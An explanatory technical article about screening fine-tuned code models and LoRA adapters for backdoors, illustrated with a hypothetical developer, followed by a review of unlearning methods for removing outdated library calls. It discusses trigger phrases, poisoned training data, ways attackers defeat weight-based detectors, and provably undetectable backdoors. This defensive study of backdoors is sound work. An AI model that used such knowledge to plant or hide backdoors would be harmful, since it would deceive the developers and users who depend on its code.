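Comparing activations or next-word probabilities worked well on ordinary backdoors, but comparing weights worked best overall. This method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's in each layer, finds the directions in which the weights changed most, and translates those directions into words while allowing for the effect of later layers. Its top ten words included a revealing one in 11 of the 12 settings. No method resisted every attempt to hide a backdoor from it, so a defender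 who uses only one can miss a backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, and they knew which word to look for. Mira doesn't, so she would have to read the lists and decide whether a word such as "admin" is suspicious in a model for web code.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their weight methods, which looks for the trigger rather than the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in a backdoored model. The high rank reflected the phrase's presence in the training data and didn't show whether the phrase changed the model's behaviour. So if "Larkspur" turns up on Mira's list, she has a reason to test it. She can write 20 requests with the word and the same 20 without, and compare the code the model produces.

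### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method finds the trigger without running the suspect model. It relies on the idea that fine-tuning a model to detect a token must change the early layers in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. The method therefore calculates how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary.

This ranking is almost useless on its own because most of the pattern comes from the base model. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, their rankings correlated at 0.78. The method therefore calculates the same scores for at least five clean fine-tunes of that base, then gives each token a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the suspect model's score exceeds the clean average.

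In one test, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answers. The method ranked all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, and "ledger" came first. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than if the settings had been adjusted afterwards.

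Those models have fewer than half a billion weights, compared with Alder's seven billion, and the task was artificial. Khilar quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", and also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that Alder has no backdoor, but a strange phrase at the top of the list would give Mira something specific to test.

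She would also need at least five clean fine-tunes of Alder. Downloading them from other strangers would bring back the original problem, so she would have to train them herself on examples she trusts. Khilar found that the clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same subject as the suspect model.

Mira should search the uncompressed Alder-Web from the second uploader's repository and then compress it herself, because the rounding in her compressed copy blurs the changes from fine-tuning. This takes some computing time, but she no longer has to trust the third uploader. If tern42's separate LoRA adapter is still on the hub, she can also run it through classifiers built for adapters.

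### Inferring the training data

The difference between two models also holds clues about the examples behind it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a large collection of public text. For each text x, they calculate g(x), the direction in which training on it would push the base model's weights. They then choose a set of texts B that makes this sum as large as possible:

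Σ g(x) · (W_tuned − W_base), over all x in B

They look for texts that together would push the base model towards the fine-tuned one. They add texts one at a time, accounting for those already chosen, because the best matches tend to be near-copies of one another. The fine-tuned model supplies any labels the texts need.

To check the selection, they trained a new model on it. In one test, models sorted news articles into four topics. A model trained on 1,000 random texts was right 65 per cent of the time, one trained on the selected texts 80 per cent, and one trained on the real data 88 per cent. They also tested web text, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 3.3 with random texts, 2.3 with the selected ones and 2.0 with the real data.

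The selected texts work as a substitute for the real training data. In the web-text test, they were hardly closer to it than random texts were, by the researchers' measure of distance (1.329 against 1.331). So the method could tell Mira that Alder-Web behaves as if tern42 had trained it on old web tutorials, but it wouldn't show her the examples he used. It can't select his poisoned examples unless the public collection happens to contain them.

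It might help more if Mira suspects a particular source. Morris and colleagues found that the selection improved as the share of real training data in the collection rose, and they suggest that someone could locate the real examples if they are public. Mira could search a dataset that tern42 names on his model card, or one that others have reported as poisoned. Microsoft's scanner is more useful for text that exists nowhere else, because the outputs it draws from the model can include the examples themselves.

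### Backdoors that no practical search can find

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a neural network that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation (a way to scramble programs so that two that do the same thing look alike) both exist. It also assumes that developers normally scramble their networks in this way before release. The version for language models also requires a method of hiding messages in ordinary text.

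Khilar notes that such proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who has to install a backdoor by training on poisoned examples has less control over the result, and Khilar cites a theoretical argument that any backdoor simple enough to learn this way can also be reconstructed from the weights. tern42 could in principle upload weights he built by hand. But Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and a network scrambled as they describe would be hard to pass off as an ordinary fine-tune of Alder, because its weights would differ from Alder's by more than the small changes that fine-tuning makes.

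## Screening LoRA adapters from their weights alone

Suppose Mira finds tern42's original LoRA adapter still on the hub. It is much easier to inspect than Alder-Web because it is smaller and contains only tern42's changes. If it has rank 16 and changes four matrices of 4,096 rows and columns in each of 32 layers, it holds about 17 million numbers, compared with Alder's seven billion. Mira can examine them without running the model or guessing the trigger, which also makes this kind of check attractive to hubs. The check in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) took less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. However, it is hard to know what a poisoned adapter looks like.

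### Individual weights and their arrangement

Two 2024 studies looked for traces of poisoning in the weights of code models and found almost none. In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of Microsoft's CodeBERT to judge whether a C function is vulnerable, one on clean data and the other on poisoned data with renamed variables as triggers. The poisoned copy gave the planted answer on 99 per cent of functions with a trigger, but its attention weights had nearly the same distribution as the clean copy's.

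Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings*, added Salesforce's CodeT5 and compared each fine-tuned model with its starting point. Poisoned CodeBERT was slightly further from its original weights than clean CodeBERT, but poisoned CodeT5 was slightly closer than clean CodeT5. The clearest difference was in the activations, where functions with a trigger formed separate clusters in the poisoned models, roughly one for each kind of trigger. To see these clusters, a defender must already have inputs that contain the trigger.

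A distribution of individual weights also leaves out how the weights are arranged. These two matrices contain the same four numbers:

| First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

The first matrix doubles each of its two inputs and keeps them separate, so its singular values are 2 and 2. The second also doubles its inputs but adds them into one output, so its singular values are about 2.83 and 0.

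Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. A part's singular value is its strength. A rank-16 update has at most 16 parts, and *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the strongest ones correspond to the main abilities a model gained in fine-tuning. A backdoor that turns one word into one fixed reply needs little more than a single strong part, so a poisoned update should be concentrated in fewer parts than one learned from varied clean examples.

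### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. It describes the update to a matrix, ΔW = B × A, by five statistics. With singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, they are:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²);
- the concentration, E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ), which is the strongest part's share of the total;
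- the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of part j, which is high when the parts are about equally strong;
- the kurtosis, K, the average of (x − mean)⁴ over all entries x of the update, divided by the square of their variance, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Here are the first four for two invented rank-4 updates whose singular values both add up to 10:

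| Statistic | Singular values 4, 3, 2, 1 | Singular values 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 8 |
| Overall size | 5.48 | 8.09 |
| Concentration | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.71 |

The second update is more suspicious because its strongest part makes up 80 per cent of the total, and its entropy is about half of 1.39, the maximum, which occurs when all four parts are equal.

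Kurtosis depends on the entries themselves. If an update has eight entries, four of them 1 and four −1, its kurtosis is 1. If six entries are 0 and the other two are 2 and −2, the variance is the same but the kurtosis is 4.

The detector calculates the five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. The first four statistics are quick to compute because a rank-16 update has the same non-zero singular values as a 16 × 16 matrix that the detector can calculate directly from A and B.

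A logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b))

Each z is one of the 20 numbers, rescaled by its average and spread in the training examples. The regression learns the weights w and the constant b from adapters already labelled clean or poisoned. If the two groups' scores don't overlap on a held-back part of these examples, the detector sets its alarm threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one.

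### Perfect results on simple backdoors

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three small models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). They calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. Each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly.

The test adapters were new, but they had the same backdoors as the calibration adapters. In both sets, half of the poisoned adapters responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". The planted reply was apparently always "HACKED". As with BAIT, the result may not carry over to insecure code, which has no single reply for the weight update to concentrate on.

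The clean test adapters were trained on general instructions, arithmetic and question answering. None were trained to write code, although 50 of the 400 adapters in the calibration set were. The adapters also seem to have changed only layer 21, the layer used for detection. An ordinary adapter changes many layers, and the choice of layer affects detection. On a combined measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

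The best single statistic differed by base model. Kurtosis was best on Llama, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 (0.5 is guessing). Concentration was best on Qwen and entropy on Gemma, each at about 0.83. The largest singular value and the overall size were the weakest on all three. Screening adapters for another base model therefore requires repeating the calibration.

For Alder, that means training 500 adapters, 100 of them deliberately poisoned, which would take Mira about three and a half days at ten minutes each. A hub could do this once for each popular base model, but Khilar's trigger search is more practical for one developer because it needs only a few clean fine-tunes and returns candidate trigger words as well as a verdict.

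The weights can sometimes reveal a planted reply too. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest part of the update to one Llama matrix into a ranked list of words. When 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, a form of the planted reply, "HACK", ranked about fifth on average. When 1 per cent were poisoned, it was usually missing from the top 20.

An attacker who knows about the detector could try to train an adapter that avoids its warning signs, a problem Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave open. Other work, including *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar kind of distortion to repair adapters instead of flagging them.

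### Other models, other warning signs

Lelle also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, but with a different statistic. These adapters adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the model label any input that began with a certain phrase as harmless.

Lelle measured the size of the update in each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changed, then calculated how much these sizes varied. The sizes varied more in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones. The gap was only about 1 per cent, but a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate the two groups this way by chance about once in 46,000 tries.

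The measures of concentration, by contrast, performed close to chance. This contradicts Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who found concentration useful and size the weakest sign. The two studies used different models, tasks and planted replies. Lelle's poisoned updates had also grown most in the matrices outside attention, which the other detector does not examine.

Lelle's statistic then failed on Qwen2.5-7B, a model about as big as Alder. Its ROC-AUC on 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters was 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting values of LoRA training shifted the statistic more than the poisoning did. Training more clean adapters would not help, because the statistic's range on clean adapters already covered most of its values on poisoned ones.

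On Llama-3.2-1B, the average size of the updates perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, while the variation between sizes did not. But with only three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all the poisoned adapters above all the clean ones one time in 20. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence when there are many statistics to choose from.

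The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The one Lelle set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. This is easy to fix because the adapter's configuration file gives the rank, but the defender then needs clean adapters of each rank for comparison.

Running the adapters worked better across models than examining their weights alone. Lelle put a set of test phrases in front of ordinary inputs and counted how often each changed the answer. Thresholds set on the 1.5B model also correctly classified every adapter tested this way from the 7B model and from Llama. However, some of the test phrases were similar to the trigger. When Lelle planted a different trigger and left out any phrases resembling it, the test no longer reliably distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones.

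A larger classifier also has trouble with unfamiliar backdoors. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, gave a neural network the complete updates instead of a summary, which is about a billion numbers per adapter for a model with seven billion weights. They also published 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for training and testing such detectors. PEFTGuard was right 98 to 100 per cent of the time on the kinds of backdoor it was trained on.

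Sun and colleagues then trained the classifier on one way of inserting triggers and tested it on another. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 64 per cent in 11 of 12 combinations (guessing would give 50). Training on three kinds of trigger, using a method designed to carry over to new kinds, raised accuracy on a fourth to between 90 and 95 per cent. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters also worked on three variants of LoRA but scored 50 per cent on a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the base model's matrices have different dimensions. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later work also found a way to make PEFTGuard ineffective.

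These detectors may learn how an adapter was made more readily than whether it is harmful. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained a classifier to tell healthy adapters from ones trained to prefer bad answers, and it made no mistakes on 11 test adapters. Paul also built adapters by calculating the weight changes directly, without training, and the classifier rated all of them healthier than every adapter trained to prefer bad answers. The calculated adapters could no longer produce coherent text, so anyone who tried them would have noticed. Still, a clean result means little for an adapter made by a method missing from the detector's training examples.

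### A hundred poisoned adapters among 100,000

A detector that raises no false alarms in testing could still overwhelm a hub with them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters for each model and saw no false alarms. As with the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, this rules out only high false-alarm rates. Here, that means rates above about 5.8 per cent, because a detector with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 50 clean adapters (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

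Suppose a hub screens 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and the detector catches all 100. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent, it would also flag about 5,800 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be real. The last column of the table shows how many clean adapters a detector would have to screen without a false alarm to support each rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 99,900 clean adapters | Share of alarms that are real | Clean test adapters needed |
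|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | about 5,800 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% | about 3,000 |

The true rate could be far below 5.8 per cent. Pooling the three models gives 150 clean adapters and an upper limit of about 2 per cent, although each model had its own detector. But the rate could be higher on a real hub, because strangers' adapters vary much more in rank, training time and subject than the 50 in the test. Lelle puts the number of adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands, so the example is fairly small.

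A hub also has to choose the alarm threshold without knowing how many adapters are poisoned. *Z-PEFT* (2026), which tests a newer detector on the collection from Sun and colleagues, reports accuracy at a threshold chosen with that number known. Its limitations section says practical use would require separate calibration.

A hub could still use screening as a first step, then run a slower check, such as Microsoft's trigger scanner, on the 5,900 flagged adapters instead of all 100,000.

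Mira has only one adapter to judge, so how much an alarm should worry her depends on how likely she thought a backdoor was beforehand. If she had no particular reason for doubt and put the chance at 1 in 1,000, an alarm would raise it to less than 2 per cent at the worst-case false-alarm rate. If "Larkspur" had turned up in her earlier search and she put the chance at 1 in 10, the same alarm would raise it to about 66 per cent. Both figures assume that the detector catches every backdoor of the kind she fears, which no one has shown for insecure code. If she has other adapters to choose from, she might reasonably reject a flagged one in either case.

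### Why outdated calls should leave no such mark

Even a good adapter detector would probably not help Mira find outdated library calls. The detectors look for signs of a narrow rule that connects a trigger to a reply. A model learns old calls from thousands of ordinary programs that use `torch.norm` or `DataFrame.append` for many purposes, alongside many other functions. An adapter trained on tutorials from 2021 should therefore look much like one trained on tutorials from 2026. None of these studies tested this, so it is an inference from how the detectors work.

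The activation comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* would probably miss the old calls too, because it detects the subject that the examples share. Web tutorials are about web programming whether the calls in them are old or new.

An exception could arise if nearly all of tern42's examples used the same old function in the same way, since the update might then be concentrated enough to set off an alarm. A harmless adapter that had learned to start every file with a company's copyright notice might also set one off, because concentration is a sign of a narrow habit, whether or not the habit is bad.

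The old calls usually come from Alder itself. If tern42's training did not affect how Alder uses `torch.norm`, Mira could examine every weight in his adapter without finding out that the finished model will write the old call.

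## Correcting outdated library knowledge in the weights

Most of the old calls come from Alder itself, so rejecting tern42's adapter won't remove them. Mira can correct the model's answers as they come in, or someone can change the weights so that the model stops writing the old calls. Correcting the answers takes far less work and is usually enough for a single developer.

### Correcting the answers

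The easiest step is to put current documentation in the prompt. Mira adds a few lines with the names and parameters of the functions she uses most. She can do this with any model, including one that runs only on its maker's servers, and she can edit the text the day a library changes. But the lines take up space in every prompt, and she has to guess which functions will come up. Even with the full documentation in the prompt, a third of the answers in tests by Ashik and colleagues still failed to run. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried INSERTPROMPT, a related method that adds guidance to the prompt, and found it not yet effective or accurate enough.

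A linter, a program that checks code for known bad patterns without running it, works on the finished answer. Mira can turn her list of old and new calls into linter rules. The linter takes very little compute to run, and it also finds old calls that her colleagues wrote. Some linters can rename a call automatically, but a new name isn't always enough. PyTorch's `torch.svd` splits a matrix into three parts, and a program has to transpose the third part (swap its rows and columns) before rebuilding the matrix. The replacement, `torch.linalg.svd`, returns that part already transposed. If a linter changes only the name, the program transposes it a second time, and with a square matrix it runs without an error but gives the wrong result.

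REPLACEAPI, also from Wang, Huang and colleagues, searches the model's answer for an old call, deletes it and everything after it, and writes the replacement in its place. The model then continues from there, so it can fit the arguments to the new call. This corrected more than 85 per cent of the old calls for every open model they tested.

Lin and colleagues later tested REPLACEAPI on three small code models, using prompts on which the models consistently wrote the old call. About 98 per cent of the corrected answers contained the replacement. It can be missing because the model sometimes alters what the program inserted, as when it turned `torch.linalg.eig` into `torch.linalg.eigvalsh`, a different function. The whole line matched the original programmer's in only 13 to 23 per cent of cases, although a line with different arguments can still be correct.

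REPLACEAPI is slower because it writes part of the answer twice. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it took 3.31 seconds per answer, against 1.56 seconds for a version of the model that wrote the replacement straight away. But every prompt in this test needed correcting. If Alder-Web writes an old call in one answer out of ten, the average delay is under 0.2 seconds. Mira may be more bothered that answers no longer appear word by word, because the program has to check the whole answer first.

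### Editing the model

With REPLACEAPI, the model keeps making the same mistake and a program has to catch it each time. Model editing instead changes selected knowledge in the weights and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods in work first released in November 2025. They tested each method on the prompts used for the edits, reworded versions of those prompts, different real code that had led the model to the same outdated call, and unrelated code, where the answers should not change.

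Several well-known editing methods produced the replacement function in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. They were designed to change facts such as who is president of the United States, which have a clear subject, relation and object. The link between a stretch of code and the function that should come next is much looser. GRACE, which stores each edit in a separate memory, produced the replacement on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 97.8 per cent of the edited prompts but only 6.3 per cent of the reworded ones, so it had done little more than memorise the prompts.

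The best results came from AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives larger updates to the parts of the model that matter most. However, it also changed the function the model chose on about half of the unrelated prompts. To limit this damage, Lin and colleagues built AdaLoRA-L, which edits only some layers. It gives each layer i a score:

Sᵢ = (1/n) × Σⱼ (∂L / ∂wᵢⱼ)²

L is the model's loss on the replacement's name, wᵢⱼ is weight j in that layer, and n is the number of editable weights there. A high score means that small changes to the layer would strongly affect how likely the model is to write the replacement. Layers that score high for every function probably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them. From the rest, it edits those that score high for the function being updated. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it froze 8 of the 36 layers and edited another 8.

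| Method, on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Replacement written, edited prompts | Replacement written, different code | Whole line correct, edited prompts | Whole line correct, different code | Same function as before, unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 60.4% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 74.3% | 63.9% | 21.4% | 88.1% |
| REPLACEAPI | 97.8% | 97.2% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 99.2% |

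An edit with AdaLoRA-L took 3.8 seconds on average, on a graphics card that a developer might own. Lin and colleagues recommend it when the replacement takes different arguments, because the edited model got the whole line right far more often than REPLACEAPI did. In the table, that advantage appears only on the prompts used in the editing. On different code, which is what Mira would be writing, the two methods got about the same share of whole lines right, and REPLACEAPI produced the replacement's name much more often. The other two models showed the same pattern.

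### Making the old call less likely

Unlearning aims to make the old call unlikely, but most methods don't specify what the model should write instead. The model may write the old call less often while the information remains in its weights, so showing that it is gone takes separate tests. The methods differ in their loss, the number that training reduces. In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y⁻ is a completion that contains the old call, and P(y⁻ | x) is the probability that the model gives to that completion. Training averages the loss over the forget set, a collection of such prompt-completion pairs.

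Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training makes a completion more likely by reducing −log P, and gradient ascent reverses the sign:

L = log P(y⁻ | x)

If the probability of the outdated call falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the loss falls from −0.69 to −4.61. At 0.01 per cent the loss is −9.21, and it has no minimum. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped writing the call, which can damage other abilities that depend on the same weights.

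Gradient difference adds a second term, for a completion yʳ from the retain set, the examples on which the model should stay as it was:

L = log P(y⁻ | x) − log P(yʳ | xʳ)

Training now makes the old completion less likely and the retained one more likely at the same time.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. It compares the model with P₀, the original model before unlearning:

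L = −log σ(−β × log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β sets how closely the model stays to the original. With β = 1, the loss simplifies to log(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the new probability to the original one. At the start, r is 1 and the gradient is half as large as in gradient ascent. Once the old completion is 100 times less likely than it was originally, the gradient is about 1 per cent as large.

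A simpler variant, SimNPO, needs no copy of the original model. It also divides by the number of tokens in the completion, |y⁻|, so that long completions don't dominate:

L = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β / |y⁻|) × log P(y⁻ | x))

Dividing by the length makes the push last much longer. For example, a line might have ten tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 90 per cent. With β = 1, once the line has become 100 times less likely, NPO's push has faded to about 2 per cent of its initial strength, but SimNPO's is still at about three quarters. This may be why SimNPO did more damage than NPO in the comparison below.

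### Sharing out the probability

Small errors matter more in code than in prose, because one wrong bracket can stop a program from running. Jiang, Dong and colleagues found in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) that gradient ascent and similar methods removed about 90 per cent of the targeted code but cut general coding ability by more than 60 per cent. Some of the damaged models gave empty answers, and others repeated line breaks or wrote code with broken syntax.

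Their own method, PROD, trains the model towards a corrected version of its original probabilities. Suppose a model has written `torch.` and gives the next token these probabilities: `norm` 60 per cent, `linalg` 20, `abs` 8, `sqrt` 4, and many rarer tokens 8 in total. PROD goes through these steps:

1. It sets `norm` to zero and scales up the others in proportion, so `linalg` has 50 per cent, `abs` 20, `sqrt` 10 and the rest 20.
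2. It keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 80 per cent, which here are `linalg`, `abs` and `sqrt`. Without this step, the scaling would also boost a long tail of unlikely tokens.
3. It scales these up again, to 62.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent.

The result is the target distribution p_T. Training then brings the model's own probabilities close to it at every position t in the completion:

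L = −Σₜ Σ_w p_T(w) × log P(w)

The inner sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues always calculate the target from the original model. When they recalculated it during training, the model tended to collapse into repeating its most common token.

PROD gives the replacement only the share of probability it already had among the alternatives. In this example, `linalg` was the clear second choice, so it gains the most. If the original model rarely wrote the replacement, most of the probability goes to other functions.

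### Teaching the replacement as well

CURE, from Tran and colleagues, deals with this by training on pairs. For each completion with the old call, y⁻, it has a matching one with the replacement, y⁺, and adds a contrastive loss:

L_ctr = −log σ(m⁺ − m⁻)

where m⁺ is the average of log P over the tokens of y⁺, and m⁻ is the same for y⁻. If the tokens of the new line have an average probability of 20 per cent and those of the old line 80 per cent, the loss is −log(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8)), or 1.61. If the two are reversed, it is 0.22. CURE adds this, with a weight λ that Tran and colleagues set to 1, to the loss of either PROD or SimNPO:

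L_CURE = L_unlearn + λ × L_ctr

For prompts from old code, Tran and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the new lines and told it to change only the call. For prompts from current code, they used the original programmer's line.

The results for StarCoder2-3B show the difference. HumanEval, in the last column, is a standard set of small programming tasks with automatic tests.

| StarCoder2-3B | Old call | Replacement | Neither | HumanEval tasks solved on the first try |
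|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| PROD | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% | 14.5% |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% | 15.2% |

PROD cut the share of answers with old calls by 45.7 points, but the share with the replacement rose by only 11.4. The other 34.3 points went to answers with neither call, as expected from a method that redistributes probability among whatever the model already preferred. With CURE, the replacement became the most common answer, though the share with neither call was still higher than before unlearning.

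The model's success rate on HumanEval also fell by about a sixth. First-try success fell for all four models that Tran and colleagues tested and under every unlearning method, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. They call the losses across these models minor, and CURE caused smaller losses than PROD.

The figures for old calls are also optimistic, because they come from the same examples that Tran and colleagues used in the unlearning. On new prompts from current code, PROD raised the share of replacements by a relative 30.4 per cent and CURE by 40.3 per cent, a much smaller gap. The researchers had no unseen prompts from old code, where Mira will encounter most of the old calls.

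### Insecure code and other targets

Jiang and colleagues tested PROD on three kinds of unwanted code. One test used 100 files as stand-ins for copyrighted code. Another, on outdated functions, covered 252 Python packages. They split each package's examples at a middle version number and treated the earlier half as outdated, so that half can include functions that no maintainer ever deprecated.

The test on insecure code comes closest to the problem tern42 might have caused. It used 1,916 examples of insecure code in eight programming languages, covering 50 weaknesses from the CWE list. Jiang and colleagues first trained CodeLlama-7B on the examples, mixed with about nine times as much ordinary code, so that it would learn them. After the unlearning, they gave the model the code that came just before each weakness and let it continue. Half of the forgetting score measured how little the continuations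 resembled the original insecure code, and the other half was the share in which a static analyser found no insecure line.

A model that writes nothing would do very well on both halves, so the forgetting score means little without a measure of general ability such as HumanEval. Jiang and colleagues therefore scored each method by the share of competing results that it at least matched on both measures and beat on one or more. For insecure code, PROD scored 0.704 and the next best method, NPO, scored 0.245. For outdated functions the gap was small, 0.580 against 0.516.

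The paper compares PROD only with methods that don't train on a retain set. Gradient ascent, NPO and the others train on the forget set alone, or at most also on a stock reply such as "I don't know". The comparison doesn't show whether PROD is better than gradient difference, which does use a retain set.

### Eight methods on the same old calls

Liu and colleagues included gradient difference in their 2026 benchmark, MUDAPIBench. The benchmark contains 7,746 examples for unlearning, divided among Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, StarCoder2-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and nearly as many held-out prompts for testing. In each example, the model had written the old call. The correction is a LoRA adapter, so a user could switch it off.

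Besides the five methods already described, they tested three others. KL adds to gradient ascent a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Random labels trains the model to answer the old prompts with unrelated text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer "I don't know" to the old call. AdaLoRA-L served as a comparison from model editing. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with the old and new calls measured on the held-back prompts:

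| Method | Old call | Replacement | Same function as before, unrelated code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% | 20.0% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0% | 4.0% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| KL | 3.6% | 14.4% | 68.9% | 50.6% |
| Random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| DPO | 10.2% | 28.6% | 92.5% | 47.0% |
| NPO | 12.9% | 28.1% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
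| SimNPO | 1.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 41.5% |
| PROD | 12.7% | 15.5% | 76.1% | 45.7% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.7% | 86.2% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

Gradient difference is the only method that almost eliminated the old call and left the rest of the model nearly intact. The choice of retain set probably explains much of this. For each prompt in the forget set, Liu and colleagues took the model's five answers, found the most common function other than the old one, and kept an answer that used it for the retain set. In the prompt where a robot checks whether it has reached its goal, that answer was a line with `torch.abs`. Training therefore pushed the model away from the old call and towards something it already tended to write in the same place. KL also used the retain set, but only to keep the model's probabilities where they were.

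Liu and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the activations in each layer. Gradient difference changed them little, while random labels changed them most, especially in the later layers. Small changes alone don't explain gradient difference's result, because NPO and DPO changed the activations just as little but left two to three times as many old calls on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

Gradient difference has a less clear lead on the other two models. On StarCoder2-3B it cut old calls from 28.1 to 3.8 per cent, but use of the replacement rose only from 14.5 to 15.1 per cent. It also changed the function on about 15 per cent of unrelated prompts. NPO changed it on fewer than 1 per cent, but 15.0 per cent of its answers still contained the old call. A developer who cares most about preserving the model's other behaviour could reasonably choose NPO and use a linter to catch the remaining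 old calls.

Results also varied by library. After gradient difference, 14 to 21 per cent of answers to the held-back SciPy prompts still used the old call, compared with at most 2.4 per cent for TensorFlow. Liu and colleagues checked only which functions appear in an answer and did not run the completed programs, so the rates don't show whether the new code works.

### Calls deprecated after the training data ended

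Liu and colleagues found that functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were harder to remove with gradient difference, an unlearning method, than functions deprecated earlier. They left Qwen2.5-Coder-3B out of this comparison because every function in its set was already deprecated when its training data ended in February 2024.

| Model and when the call was deprecated | Old call after unlearning | Replacement after unlearning |
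|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B, before its data ended | 3.5% | 15.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B, after its data ended | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, before its data ended | 1.7% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, after its data ended | 12.2% | 17.4% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the model saw in training. If the maintainers deprecated a function in 2021, training data up to 2023 already shows people moving away from it, and unlearning continues a trend the model has partly learned. If they deprecated it in 2024, all the model's examples show normal, correct use, and it may never have seen the replacement.

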